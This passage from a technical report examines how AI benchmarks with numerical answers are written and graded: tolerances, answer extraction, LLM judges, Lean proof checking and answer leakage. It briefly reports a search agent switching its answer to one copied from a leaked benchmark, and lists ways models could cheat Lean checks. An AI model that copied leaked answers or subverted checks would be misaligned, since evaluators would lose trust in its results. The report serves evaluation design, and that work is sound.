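| Conventions | Distances "from the planet's centre" | 1.593, treating them as heights above the surface |
| Sign | "total change in speed from the two burns" | −2.703, the final speed minus the initial speed |
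| Precision | "to three decimal places" | 2.4 or 2.45 |
| Assumptions | "two brief engine burns" | About 2.703, for a weak engine that runs all the way |
| A single solution | "smallest possible", with two burns | 2.959, for a detour out to 60,000 km and back |

A numerical answer can depend on how the solver rounds a constant, even when the question seems to supply everything. If the item gave the planet's mass as 3.75 × 10²⁴ kg instead of its gravitational parameter, the solver would have to multiply the mass by the gravitational constant. Using 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ for the constant gives 2.449 km/s, while rounding it to 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ gives 2.448 km/s.

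Ran and colleagues removed formulas and well-known constants from 169 of their own problems to test whether models could supply them. The strongest of four models lost 1.8 points, and a much smaller one lost 18.5. Leaving them out therefore also tests memory, which mainly affects weaker models.

Sometimes two conventions are equally defensible but give different answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) discusses a question about the geometric mean of 8 and −10, which is the square root of −80. The answer is "undefined" if the solver uses only real numbers and 4i√5 if complex numbers are allowed. The benchmark's grader accepted only one of these. A question writer can avoid the problem by naming the convention or by storing both answers, as Ran and colleagues do for legitimate differences of sign or convention.

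A question can also have a second solution that its author didn't notice. For example, a writer could make the probe item harder by reversing it, giving a total speed change of 2.448 km/s and asking for the radius of the outer orbit. The expected answer is 30,000 km, but a radius of about 12.8 million km also fits. Reaching the larger orbit takes a bigger first burn, 2.313 km/s instead of 1.434 km/s, but orbital speeds that far out are so low that the second burn is only 0.135 km/s, and the total is the same. The question needs an upper limit on the radius to have only one answer. A writer can find such cases by plotting the result over the whole permitted range instead of solving the equation once.

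### Answers that are hard to guess

A unique answer can still be easy to guess. The designers of FrontierMath asked for answers that were large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, with less than a 1% chance of a correct random guess, according to a news report from its launch, *new secret math benchmark stumps ai models and phds alike* (2024). In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model submits its answer as a short Python function, which often returns a whole number or a symbolic expression.

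Structured answers are hard to guess because every part has to be right. If a polynomial has five coefficients and each could be any whole number from −10 to 10, there are 21⁵, or about 4 million, possible answers. If the answer is a single whole number in that range, there are only 21. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) found that 24% of the answers in the MATH training set are whole numbers from −10 to 10. For those problems, if all 21 numbers were equally likely, one guess would be right 4.8% of the time, and 20 different guesses would include the answer 95% of the time. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999 (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026), so 20 different guesses would include the answer only 2% of the time.

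Real guesses are not random, so some numerical answers are easier to guess than chance would suggest. These include the familiar physics values that Zhu and colleagues avoid, and 0, which is often the answer when symmetry makes quantities cancel. Counting problems often have small answers, and question writers tend to choose inputs that give round results. Such answers also make mistakes harder to detect, because several wrong methods can lead to 0 or 1.

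*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates the risk that models can guess the correct answer from 0 for no problem to 3 for a demonstrated one. A task that requires a decimal number can score 0. A task scores 2 or more if guessing would succeed at least 10% of the time. By that standard, even small whole numbers are acceptable answers if models get one attempt and guess at random, but not if they get several attempts.

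The Leipzig organisers set a stricter rule that someone who guessed several times without working out any details should have no realistic chance of being right. Stump and colleagues say this was sometimes hard to achieve because several questions turned out to have very few possible answers.

Writers can fix some of these questions by asking for something calculated from the original answer. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from competition mathematics. In the original question, the value of an expression was 0 when a number m was odd and 1 when it was even. The new version asks for the sum of the squares of these values for m from 1 to 2025, which is 1012. A solver is unlikely to guess 1012 outright, but one who works out the first few cases and assumes that the pattern continues will get it without knowing why the pattern holds.

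### Finding the answer by brute force

Computers can find some answers by trying possibilities until one fits. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give a certain 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six consecutive primes until their product matched.

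The researchers count this as a shortcut that bypasses the intended number theory, but that is debatable. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is correct, and estimating the size of the primes first is sensible. An author who wants to test some other method should choose numbers for which searching takes too long.

Ren and colleagues used a panel of three models to look for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions that 11 models gave to hard problems. The panel attributed between 8% and 44% of each model's correct answers to shortcuts, including searches, guesses and remembered formulas. These figures are rough because, compared with expert labels, the panel missed 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of proper solutions. The researchers treat their figures as minimums, but with those error rates the panel would overestimate the share of shortcuts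 whenever the true share was below about 30%.

A second experiment gives better evidence that shortcuts raise scores. The researchers told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that the panel judged correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost points had therefore come from answers that the panel judged to rely on shortcuts.

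The form of an answer may affect how often searching for it works. The panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, where answers are formulas, and 42% on the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for than formulas, though the two question sets differ in many other ways.

Benchmark designers can limit brute-force search by their choice of questions, as the Leipzig rules did, or by their choice of tools. In early trials at Leipzig, models with code tools tried brute force, ran out of time and did worse than they had without the tools. FrontierMath lets models run Python but stops each run after 30 seconds, though a model can start many runs. Before accepting a question, its writer can code the simplest search program that might solve it and check whether the program finishes within the limits. If it does, the question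 mainly tests whether a model can write that program.

### What a single number leaves out

Requiring a single number restricts what a benchmark can test. A program can check that the kettle takes 251 seconds to heat the water, but it can't easily mark an explanation of why a real kettle takes longer, or a choice of what to measure next to find out where the heat went. Ran and colleagues removed problems that were open-ended or had several valid answers, and they acknowledge that many real quantitative problems in their field are like this. The questions that passed Chandak and colleagues' check for unique answers also skewed towards science and mathematics, so a general benchmark limited to such questions would underrepresent other subjects.

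The Leipzig rules excluded proofs, which are a large part of mathematics. Proof-checking software can mark some proofs, as it does for the Erdős conjectures. Asking for a number instead of a proof often removes the hardest part of a problem. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that its author, who has helped select problems for competitions with numerical answers, found it surprisingly hard to write creative ones. It argues that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the difficulty lies in calculating correctly in the time allowed.

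For some open research questions, a program can check a proposed solution that isn't a proof. One such problem from Epoch AI asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. But if no such grid exists, a model that correctly says so can't get credit. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that its programs often can check only one side of a question in this way, and that some of the problems probably have no solution that a model could submit.

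## Grading a numerical answer

Even when a question has only one correct number, a grader has to find the model's answer in a reply that may be pages long. Suppose a model ends its reply to the probe item with "The burns are 1,434 m/s and 1,014 m/s, so the total is 2,448 m/s." A grading program processes this reply in four stages.

| Stage | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Finds the final answer in the text | 2,448 m/s |
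| Conversion | Changes it to the unit of the reference answer | 2.448 km/s |
| Comparison | Measures its distance from the reference answer, 2.448 km/s | 0 |
| Verdict | Checks that the distance is within the tolerance | Correct |

An error in extraction, conversion or comparison can cost the model the point even though its physics is right.

### Finding the number and its unit

Benchmarks usually tell the model how to present its final answer so that a program can find it. Abdaljalil and colleagues, for example, asked for a closing line that starts with "Final Answer:". Models don't always comply, so their program tries five patterns in order and uses the first match. It looks for the text after "Final Answer:", then the contents of a box, the number in the last displayed equation, and the text after "Therefore" or "The answer is". If all of these fail, it takes the last number in the reply,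 which may not be the answer. When a reply ends "The total is 2.448 km/s for the 2 burns", the program grades 2 instead of 2.448.

The patterns a grader looks for can greatly change a score. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) compares several ways of grading the same 4,000 replies from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, eight attempts at each of 500 problems from MATH. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 models are trained to put the final answer in a box, and many replies had only the box. The model scored 18.6% when the grader looked only for "Answer:" and 78.2% when it also looked for the box.

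Units also complicate grading. In CFE-Bench, the set of university course problems, an LLM judge extracts and compares the answers. Gao and colleagues instruct it to strip units from numbers during extraction and to accept 100 cm for 1 m during comparison. These instructions conflict because 100 cm has already become 100 by the time of the comparison. The judge may still infer the unit from the question, but it would be safer to keep the unit until after the conversion.

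### How wide to make the tolerance

Let x be the model's answer and r the reference answer. An absolute tolerance a accepts any answer within a fixed distance:

|x − r| ≤ a

A relative tolerance t makes the permitted distance proportional to the reference answer:

|x − r| ≤ t × |r|

On the probe item, an absolute tolerance of 0.01 km/s accepts answers from 2.438 to 2.458 km/s, while a relative tolerance of 1% accepts 2.424 to 2.472 km/s. A relative tolerance is the same in km/s and m/s, so designers can apply one value to a whole benchmark.

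The right tolerance depends on how far the result of a correct method can differ from the reference answer and how close the likely mistakes come to it. Suppose a solver uses the right method but rounds each of the four speeds to two significant figures. The burns are then 7.0 − 5.6 = 1.4 and 2.9 − 1.9 = 1.0, for a total of 2.4 km/s. The most tempting mistake, subtracting one circular speed from the other, gives 2.703 km/s.

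| Answer (km/s) | How the solver got it | Distance from 2.448 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | Right method, three-figure speeds | 0.1% high | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2.4 | Right method, two-figure speeds | 2.0% low | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 2.703 | Subtracting the circular speeds | 10.4% high | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 1.593 | Treating distances as altitudes | 35% low | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

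A 1% tolerance therefore rejects correct work, while a 5% tolerance accepts it and still rejects the mistake. The 2% tolerance that Abdaljalil and colleagues use would accept 2.4 by a margin of less than 0.001 km/s. The 20% that Ran and colleagues allowed in their atmospheric science test would give full marks to the wrong method here.

Rounding to two figures changes none of the speeds by more than 1.5%, but it changes the first burn by 2.4%, because that burn is a small difference between two larger speeds. With other numbers, the four rounding errors could add up to 0.2 km/s, or 8% of this answer, and even a 5% tolerance would reject correctly reasoned work. A strict grader could reply that the question asks for three decimal places, so a solver who rounds early has not followed it. That rule is fair for a model with a code interpreter if the benchmark is also meant to test precision.

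Sometimes no tolerance can separate the correct answer from a mistaken one. If the outer orbit were 10,000 km from the planet's centre instead of 30,000 km, the correct total would be 0.588 km/s and the mistaken method would give 0.590 km/s, a difference of 0.3%. Any tolerance that allowed for ordinary rounding would then accept the mistake. Before choosing a tolerance, the writer should calculate the answers that likely mistakes would produce, and change the item's numbers if any are too close to the correct answer.

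### Zero and logarithmic scales

Relative tolerance fails when the reference answer is zero, because any percentage of zero is zero. If a model's program returns 0.00000000000000003 because of rounding error, the grader marks it wrong. For answers close to zero, the tolerance is not zero but can still be too tight, and it can depend on the choice of scale. A 2% tolerance on a temperature of 0.10 °C allows an error of 0.002 degrees, but 2% of the same temperature in kelvin (273.25 K) is about 5.5 degrees.

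A common remedy is to accept an answer that meets either an absolute or a relative tolerance:

|x − r| ≤ max(a, t × |r|)

The question writer has to choose an absolute tolerance for each item, or at least for each kind of quantity. A sensible value is a small fraction of the size of the quantities that cancel to give the answer, since their size determines how large the rounding errors can be.

Relative tolerance also works badly for logarithmic quantities. The pH of a solution is minus the base-10 logarithm of its hydrogen ion concentration, so adding a fixed amount to the pH divides the concentration by a fixed factor. The answer to the weak acid problem from *ISOSCI* is a pH of 2.87, and a 2% tolerance accepts anything from 2.81 to 2.93. This allows an error of about 14% in the hydrogen ion concentration. A solver who misreads the acid's concentration as 0.12 moles per litre instead of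 0.10 gets 2.83 and passes. The permitted error in hydrogen ion concentration also grows with the pH, from about 5% at pH 1 to 74% at pH 12.

At low pH, the same 2% rule can be too strict. A solver who rounds 0.87 to 0.9 is 3.4% off and fails. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not suit pH. They reviewed 50 replies to SciBench chemistry problems by hand and found three that the grader had rejected only because of rounding conventions. They put the effect at under 0.6 percentage points, which is roughly three errors across all 585 SciBench items in their test. But three in 50 is 6%, so the effect on chemistry scores could be much larger. An absolute tolerance of 0.05 would accept 0.9 for 0.87 and allow an error of about 12% in the concentration at any pH.

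### Comparing expressions by rule

Many mathematics items have exact answers, such as fractions, roots or formulas. A grader that compares text will reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. *Symbolic comparison* instead converts both answers into mathematical expressions and uses algebra software to test whether they are equal. For example, it can confirm that √8 equals 2√2 by checking that √8 − 2√2 simplifies to zero.

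Math-Verify, a free grading program from Hugging Face, works this way. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains why the company needed it. Hugging Face's public leaderboard used 1,324 of the hardest problems from MATH and required models to finish with a fixed sentence. The old grader already used algebra software, but it rejected correct answers at every stage of grading.

| Stage | Correct answer | What the old grader did |
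|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | Found no answer |
| Conversion to an expression | 100% | Could not read the percent sign |
| Conversion to an expression | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Kept only the 0 |
| Comparison | 0.333333 for 1/3 | Treated them as different |
| Comparison | k = 1 for 1 | Treated them as different |

When Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models on the leaderboard, the average score rose by 4.66 points, but the gains varied widely. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, largely because DeepSeek models put their answers in boxes that the old grader couldn't read. The top 20 changed completely, since the old ranking had partly measured how well models copied the expected answer sentence.

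When the box was included in Qwen3-8B's replies to the MATH problems, text comparison alone gave a score of 78.2%, and adding symbolic comparison with Math-Verify raised it to 96.4%. Across two Qwen3 models, Math-Verify added 18 and 23 points on MATH, but only 1 to 3 points on two years of the AIME competition, where every answer is a whole number. This is a strong practical reason to ask for a single number, since there are few ways to write it.

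Math-Verify makes mistakes too. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), it can misjudge unusual formatting and problems with several answers. Parsing can also alter the reference answer, so the Skywork team first checks whether the model's answer matches the reference as text and uses symbolic comparison only if it doesn't. *TinyV* (2025) lists correct answers that another rule-based checker rejected, including one that differed from the reference only because the model had written infinity without a plus sign.

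Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but they do reject some correct ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one checker accepted almost no wrong answers on four collections of mathematics problems but rejected between 5% and 14% of the correct ones. False rejections can be much more common outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers from many subjects that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A checker based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them, while a language model trained to check answers accepted 78.7%. Lists and text answers caused the most false rejections, and the gap between the two checkers was especially large in physics and engineering, where answers come in many forms. Gemini also makes mistakes, so some of the rejected answers may have been wrong, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

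Symbolic comparison can accept answers that skip the work a question asks for. If a question asks for the expansion of (x − 1)², a checker that tests only for equality will accept (x − 1)² itself. A numerical item has the same problem if the grader accepts an unevaluated calculation, so the grader should accept only a plain number.

Graders can also distort comparisons between two versions of a model. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports scores for Qwen3-8B before and after training to shorten its working. The score rose from 18.6% to 85.0% with a grader that looked only for "Answer:", but fell from 96.4% to 93.0% with Math-Verify. Both changes reflect how the model formatted its answers rather than its mathematical ability. After training, it more often wrote its answer on the requested "Answer:" line and left out the box, and Math-Verify missed some of these answers. Adding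 a search for that line recovered 3.2 of the 3.4 points lost.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can recognise answers that no rule covers, but its accuracy depends heavily on how much text it has to compare.

For every CFE-Bench problem, Gao and colleagues recorded what the solver has to find, whether it is a number or a formula, and its correct value. In one problem, the solver has to find how close a heavy block gets to a wall as a light puck bounces between them. The record describes this distance and gives the formula L√(m/M). The judge extracts the matching value from the reply and compares only that value with the recorded one. If a problem requires several values, all of them have to be right.

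To test this method, experts marked Gemini 3 Flash's replies to the 305 text problems. The researchers compared these marks with the verdicts of the judge, an inexpensive GPT model, in three set-ups. The counts below are averages over repeated runs.

| What the judge compares | Agreement with experts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted values with recorded values | 98.0% | 1.25 | 4.75 |
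| The whole reply with recorded values | 96.7% | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| The whole reply with the full reference solution | 89.7% | 20.5 | 11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that long replies mislead the judge because many correct statements precede a wrong final value and fluent working looks convincing. Extraction removes nearly all of this text, but it produces a few more false rejections than comparing the whole reply with the recorded values, perhaps partly because the units are missing.

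The effect on a score depends on how good the model is. If a model's true accuracy is p, and the judge rejects a share m of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, then:

observed score = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

When the judge compared whole solutions, it rejected about 6% of Gemini 3 Flash's correct replies and accepted about 17% of its wrong ones. These errors partly cancelled out, raising the score by only about 3 points, from roughly 60% to 63%. With the same error rates, a model with a true accuracy of 20% would score 32%. Weak models gain most from a lenient judge because more of their answers are wrong. The error rates may differ for other models, as the experts marked only Gemini 3 Flash's replies.

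Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, show that the choice of judge can also change a ranking. They revised Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems, to make Omni-MATH-2, and set aside 247 problems unsuitable for this kind of grading, such as requests for proofs, leaving 4,181. Two judges then marked the same answers from five models. One was Omni-Judge, which Omni-MATH's creators had trained for this purpose, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

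| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Rank | Score from Omni-Judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 1 | 83.4% | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 2 | 87.0% | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 3 | 83.5% | 2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 4 | 77.5% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 5 | 74.9% | 5 |

Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini scored GPT-5 only a point apart, but they disagreed on 338 of its answers. Omni-Judge must have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that two judges agree on individual answers.

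Two mathematicians examined 100 of the disagreements. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those not caused by faults in the dataset, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6. Extrapolating from this sample to all 338 disagreements suggests that Omni-Judge misjudged about 6.5% of GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong.

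The gap between judges was generally largest on the hardest problems. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was 3 points on the easiest quarter and 12 on the hardest. Hard problems separate strong models, so a weak judge does the most damage where the benchmark should be most useful. Answers to hard problems can also be difficult for people to compare. In one case, the reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 gave n(n + 1)/3 rounded up to a whole number. Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer, and two mathematicians used five AI models to help them confirm that the formulas agree. If the question had asked for the value at n = 100, a simple program could have checked the answer, 3367.

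The judge also needs to apply the item's own grading rule. Ballon and colleagues set aside 54 problems that ask for an estimate and give credit according to how close it is. On one of them, GPT-5 answered 143,498 when the exact value was 130,348. Under the formula in the question, an exact answer earns 25 points and this one earns 18.4. Both judges often marked good estimates wrong because they looked only for an exact match.

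Rule-based checkers accept very few wrong answers, so a benchmark can count the answers they accept as correct and send only the rejected ones to an LLM judge. This costs less than judging every answer and gives the judge fewer chances to make mistakes. An item whose answer is one plain number rarely needs the judge.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect grader of final answers would accept a right number reached by wrong reasoning. In the CFE-Bench problem about a wire between two metal plates, the current is zero. A model would get the point even if its reasoning was that no current flows because the circuit has no battery. That reasoning is wrong because, if one side of the slab between the plates conducted better than the other, the charge inside the slab would drive a current through the wire.

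Estimates of how often this happens are rough, because the panel of models that Ren and colleagues used to look for shortcuts misjudged many solutions, and because a shortcut isn't always an error. Human experts can judge the working more reliably, but they cost much more.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe how the First Proof project tested AI systems on research mathematics. Mathematicians contributed problems from their own work that they had solved but never published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 resulting proofs without knowing their source. For seven of the ten problems, at least one referee passed at least one proof, which doesn't show that 70% of the proofs were sound. Referees also considered novelty, clarity and citations, so a low grade doesn't always mean bad reasoning. The work has to start again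 whenever a new model comes out.

The best models can now produce long arguments that withstand expert scrutiny. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where markers grade full written solutions. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. These achievements make it less plausible that strong models owe most of their correct answers to luck, but they don't show how often the working behind routine benchmark answers is wrong, because nobody checks each step of those answers.

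### Computer-checked proofs

For mathematics, a computer can check the reasoning itself. In the formal language Lean, both a statement and its proof are written as code, and a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier results and a few basic axioms. A proof with a gap fails even if it looks persuasive, and the grader needs neither a reference answer nor an LLM judge.

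FrontierMath Erdős uses this method for its 68 open conjectures, each given to the model as a Lean statement. A false conjecture is still a fair problem because the model can disprove it. Models could try to cheat by changing a definition to make the conjecture trivial, adding the conjecture as an axiom, or leaving a placeholder in place of a step. The checking program therefore requires the statement and its definitions to match the originals exactly, permits only Lean's three standard axioms, and reruns the whole proof on a separate copy of the software.

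Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Fable solved none. Because Astra solved so few, its 95% Wilson interval is wide, from about 1% to 10%. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five, and Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on computing in the process. Epoch AI's updated list shows that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from the collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 3% therefore measures what one early version of a model could do on a fixed budget, and AI systems soon did considerably better.

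The score may also understate mathematical ability, because a model has to write its argument in Lean as well as find it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model's resolution of another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model with a correct proof could easily exhaust its budget translating it into Lean.

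Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended question. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that an AI agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine formal statements came from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously resolved. Other statements were parts or variants of a problem. One conjecture used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent proved the conjecture for one meaning and disproved it for another, and it remains open for a third. All the proofs were valid, but a person still had to decide which question each one answered. For Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, Bloom chose among the existing formal statements and reviewed the 18 that AI had written.

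Proof checking is harder to apply to physics. To use it for the probe item, someone would have to define the planet's gravity, the orbits and the permitted burns in Lean, then state that 2.448 km/s is the smallest possible total to three decimal places. If the statement supplied the equations for the two burns, the model would have only arithmetic left to prove, and the item would no longer test whether the model could choose the right principles.

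## Answers that leak through the question, its source or a web search

*Answer leakage* means the answer reaches the model at test time, through the question, its attachments, its tools or a web search. A grader then can't tell whether the model worked out an answer such as 2.448 km/s or copied it. Contamination happens earlier, when test items get into the training data. Evaluators can fix a leak by changing the prompt or tools and rerunning the test, but they can't remove an item from a model that has trained on it. Even a new benchmark can leak, because a model can look up answers that appeared after its own release, as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, pointed out in late 2025.

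### Leaks inside the question

Many items start as textbook exercises or research results, whose authors had no reason to hide the answers. The table shows how the probe item could give away its answer.

| Where the answer is | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| A later part of the exercise | The item is part (a), but the prompt also includes part (b): "Using your total of 2.448 km/s, find how much fuel the probe burns." |
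| A "show that" exercise | "Show that the smallest total is 2.448 km/s" becomes "Find the smallest total and confirm that it is 2.448 km/s." |
| A figure, caption or file name | The diagram of the two orbits has the file name transfer_2448.png. |
| A worked example | The prompt first solves the problem for a planet with twice the gravitational parameter and orbits twice as large. |
| The source paper | The background text includes an abstract with the sentence "We find a minimum total of 2.448 km/s." |

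The worked example is easy to miss because only its answer matches the item's. Every speed in the transfer depends on the gravitational parameter divided by a distance, so doubling the parameter and the distances leaves the speeds unchanged. A writer can catch this by comparing each example's answer, as well as its question, with the item's.

A later part of a question can also give away an intermediate result. If part (b) states that the first burn is 1.434 km/s, the solver can skip three of the seven calculations. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would then succeed 81% of the time instead of 70%. *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level mathematics, asks the main question first and then sends short follow-up questions one at a time, so the model can't use a later question to answer an earlier one.

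Proof exercises need more careful conversion because they normally contain the conclusion to be proved. *MathAdv* (2026) rewrites suitable proof problems to ask for a quantity or an expression. One of its exercises is to prove that the smallest convex set containing a given set S is a particular triangle. A converted item would have to leave out the triangle and ask for, say, the area of the smallest convex set containing S.

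Deleting the answer can also leave a question with too many answers. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) recovers ordinary questions from miniF2F, a collection of problems prepared for proof-checking software, by selecting those that end with "Show that it is" and the answer. Its example is to find the minimum of x² − 2x + 1, which is 0. In the proof version, the solver only has to show that the expression is never less than 0. If a writer replaces this 0 with an unknown a and asks for a, −5 is also correct. The question must also state that the expression equals a for some x.

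In *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) turned theorems from research papers into questions and gave models the text leading up to each theorem, which explains the notation. They found that introductions commonly state the result informally, which can give away the answer. In one batch of 3,922 papers, they detected 14,747 theorems, of which 407 had a single exact answer, and turned these into 401 questions. A language model then removed 121 of the questions for faults such as an answer that was easy to guess or obvious from the context. The number of leaks was probably lower than 121, since that figure also includes answers that were easy to guess.

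A leak can also hide a faulty question. One theorem in Zhang and colleagues' paper gives the number of "shallow" permutations of n objects with two other properties as n²/4 + 1 for even n. The question printed in the paper leaves out the word "shallow". For n = 4, six permutations fit the question as worded, but the formula gives five. A model would be marked correct for copying the formula from the context and wrong for counting correctly.

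*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs from theoretical computer science, supplies only the definitions and notation needed to understand the theorem, which leaves out the introduction. But its selection rules occasionally let in a preliminary lemma, which might give away part of the proof.

### Leaks through web search

A model with web access may find the benchmark itself, a solution manual for the exercise or the paper behind the question. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) named this problem *search-time contamination*, which this report treats as a form of leakage. They tested three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They counted an item as affected if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face.

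Leaked answers affected about 3.4% of the items in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA. In one log, the agent compared its answer with the one in the dataset and switched to the dataset's.

The affected items might simply have been easier than the rest, so the researchers reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam is about half a point. This is enough to decide a close ranking, but far too little to explain why the strongest agent's score on the benchmark roughly tripled with search.

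Answers can also appear on sites other than Hugging Face, so Han and colleagues also limited searches to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search but still well above those with no search. Newer pages therefore seem to have helped, though some may have contained useful information rather than copied answers. The date filter was incomplete because some pages lack dates. On GPQA, none of these restrictions made much difference.

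In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical and scientific questions. They checked whether any page it read contained both the question and its answer, rather than counting visits to one site.

| Question set | Questions | Answer found online | Correct when found | Overall score with search | Overall score without search |
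|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 95% | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 98% | 94.9% | 92.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 74% | 40.6% | 28.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 24.8% | 15.4% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 89% | 76.2% | 73.2% |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, leaked far more than the others. Excluding the 507 questions whose answers the agent found would lower its score from 87% to about 85%. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points even though the agent found answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. Unless the check missed a great many leaks, nearly all of that gain must have come from something else.

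Wang and colleagues report that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest increase on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those whose search results contained no suspicious web addresses (20.8%). But the agent found leaked answers to only three of the 149 questions, and copying them could add at most 2 points. Suspicious addresses are also poor evidence of copying, because questions where they came up had higher scores on four of the six sets and lower scores on the other two.

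The paper also reports that accuracy after a leak is over 95% regardless of difficulty, but it was 74% on MedXpertQA. Websites sometimes list the options in a different order, which can lead the agent to copy the wrong letter at first. Questions with a single numerical answer lack even this limited protection because they have no options to reorder.

The frequency of leaks is also a poor guide to how much they raise a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its score was already 97% without search and rose only to 99% with it.

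### Checking the prompt for leaks

Deleting values needed to solve a question can expose a leaked answer as well as a memorised one. For the probe item, the writer can delete the gravitational parameter and both distances but keep the figure, the worked examples and the later parts. If the model still gives 2.448 km/s, the writer can remove the figure, examples and later parts too. If the model then can't answer, some of that material contained the leak. This check can miss a leak that the model needs the deleted values to find. For instance, if an attached table lists results for 50 planets, the model needs the gravitational parameter to pick the right row.

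Removing one piece of context at a time can show which piece the model depends on. Gao and colleagues did this with the images in CFE-Bench, excluding problems that could be solved without the image and those where a model could answer every sub-question without it. The method fails when the answer appears twice. If the caption and part (b) both contain the answer 2.448, the model can still find it after either one is deleted, so the writer should also test the model with each piece on its own. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the removed piece leaked the answer, because it may have contained data that any solver would need.

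Changing the leaked value is more informative than deleting it. If the writer changes the caption to 2.748 km/s and the model's answer changes to match, the model is copying. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, ran a version of this test on 135 questions from HotpotQA. Three small models searched a document collection with no planted answer, a correct one or a wrong one.

| Model | No planted answer | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted |
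|---|---|---|---|
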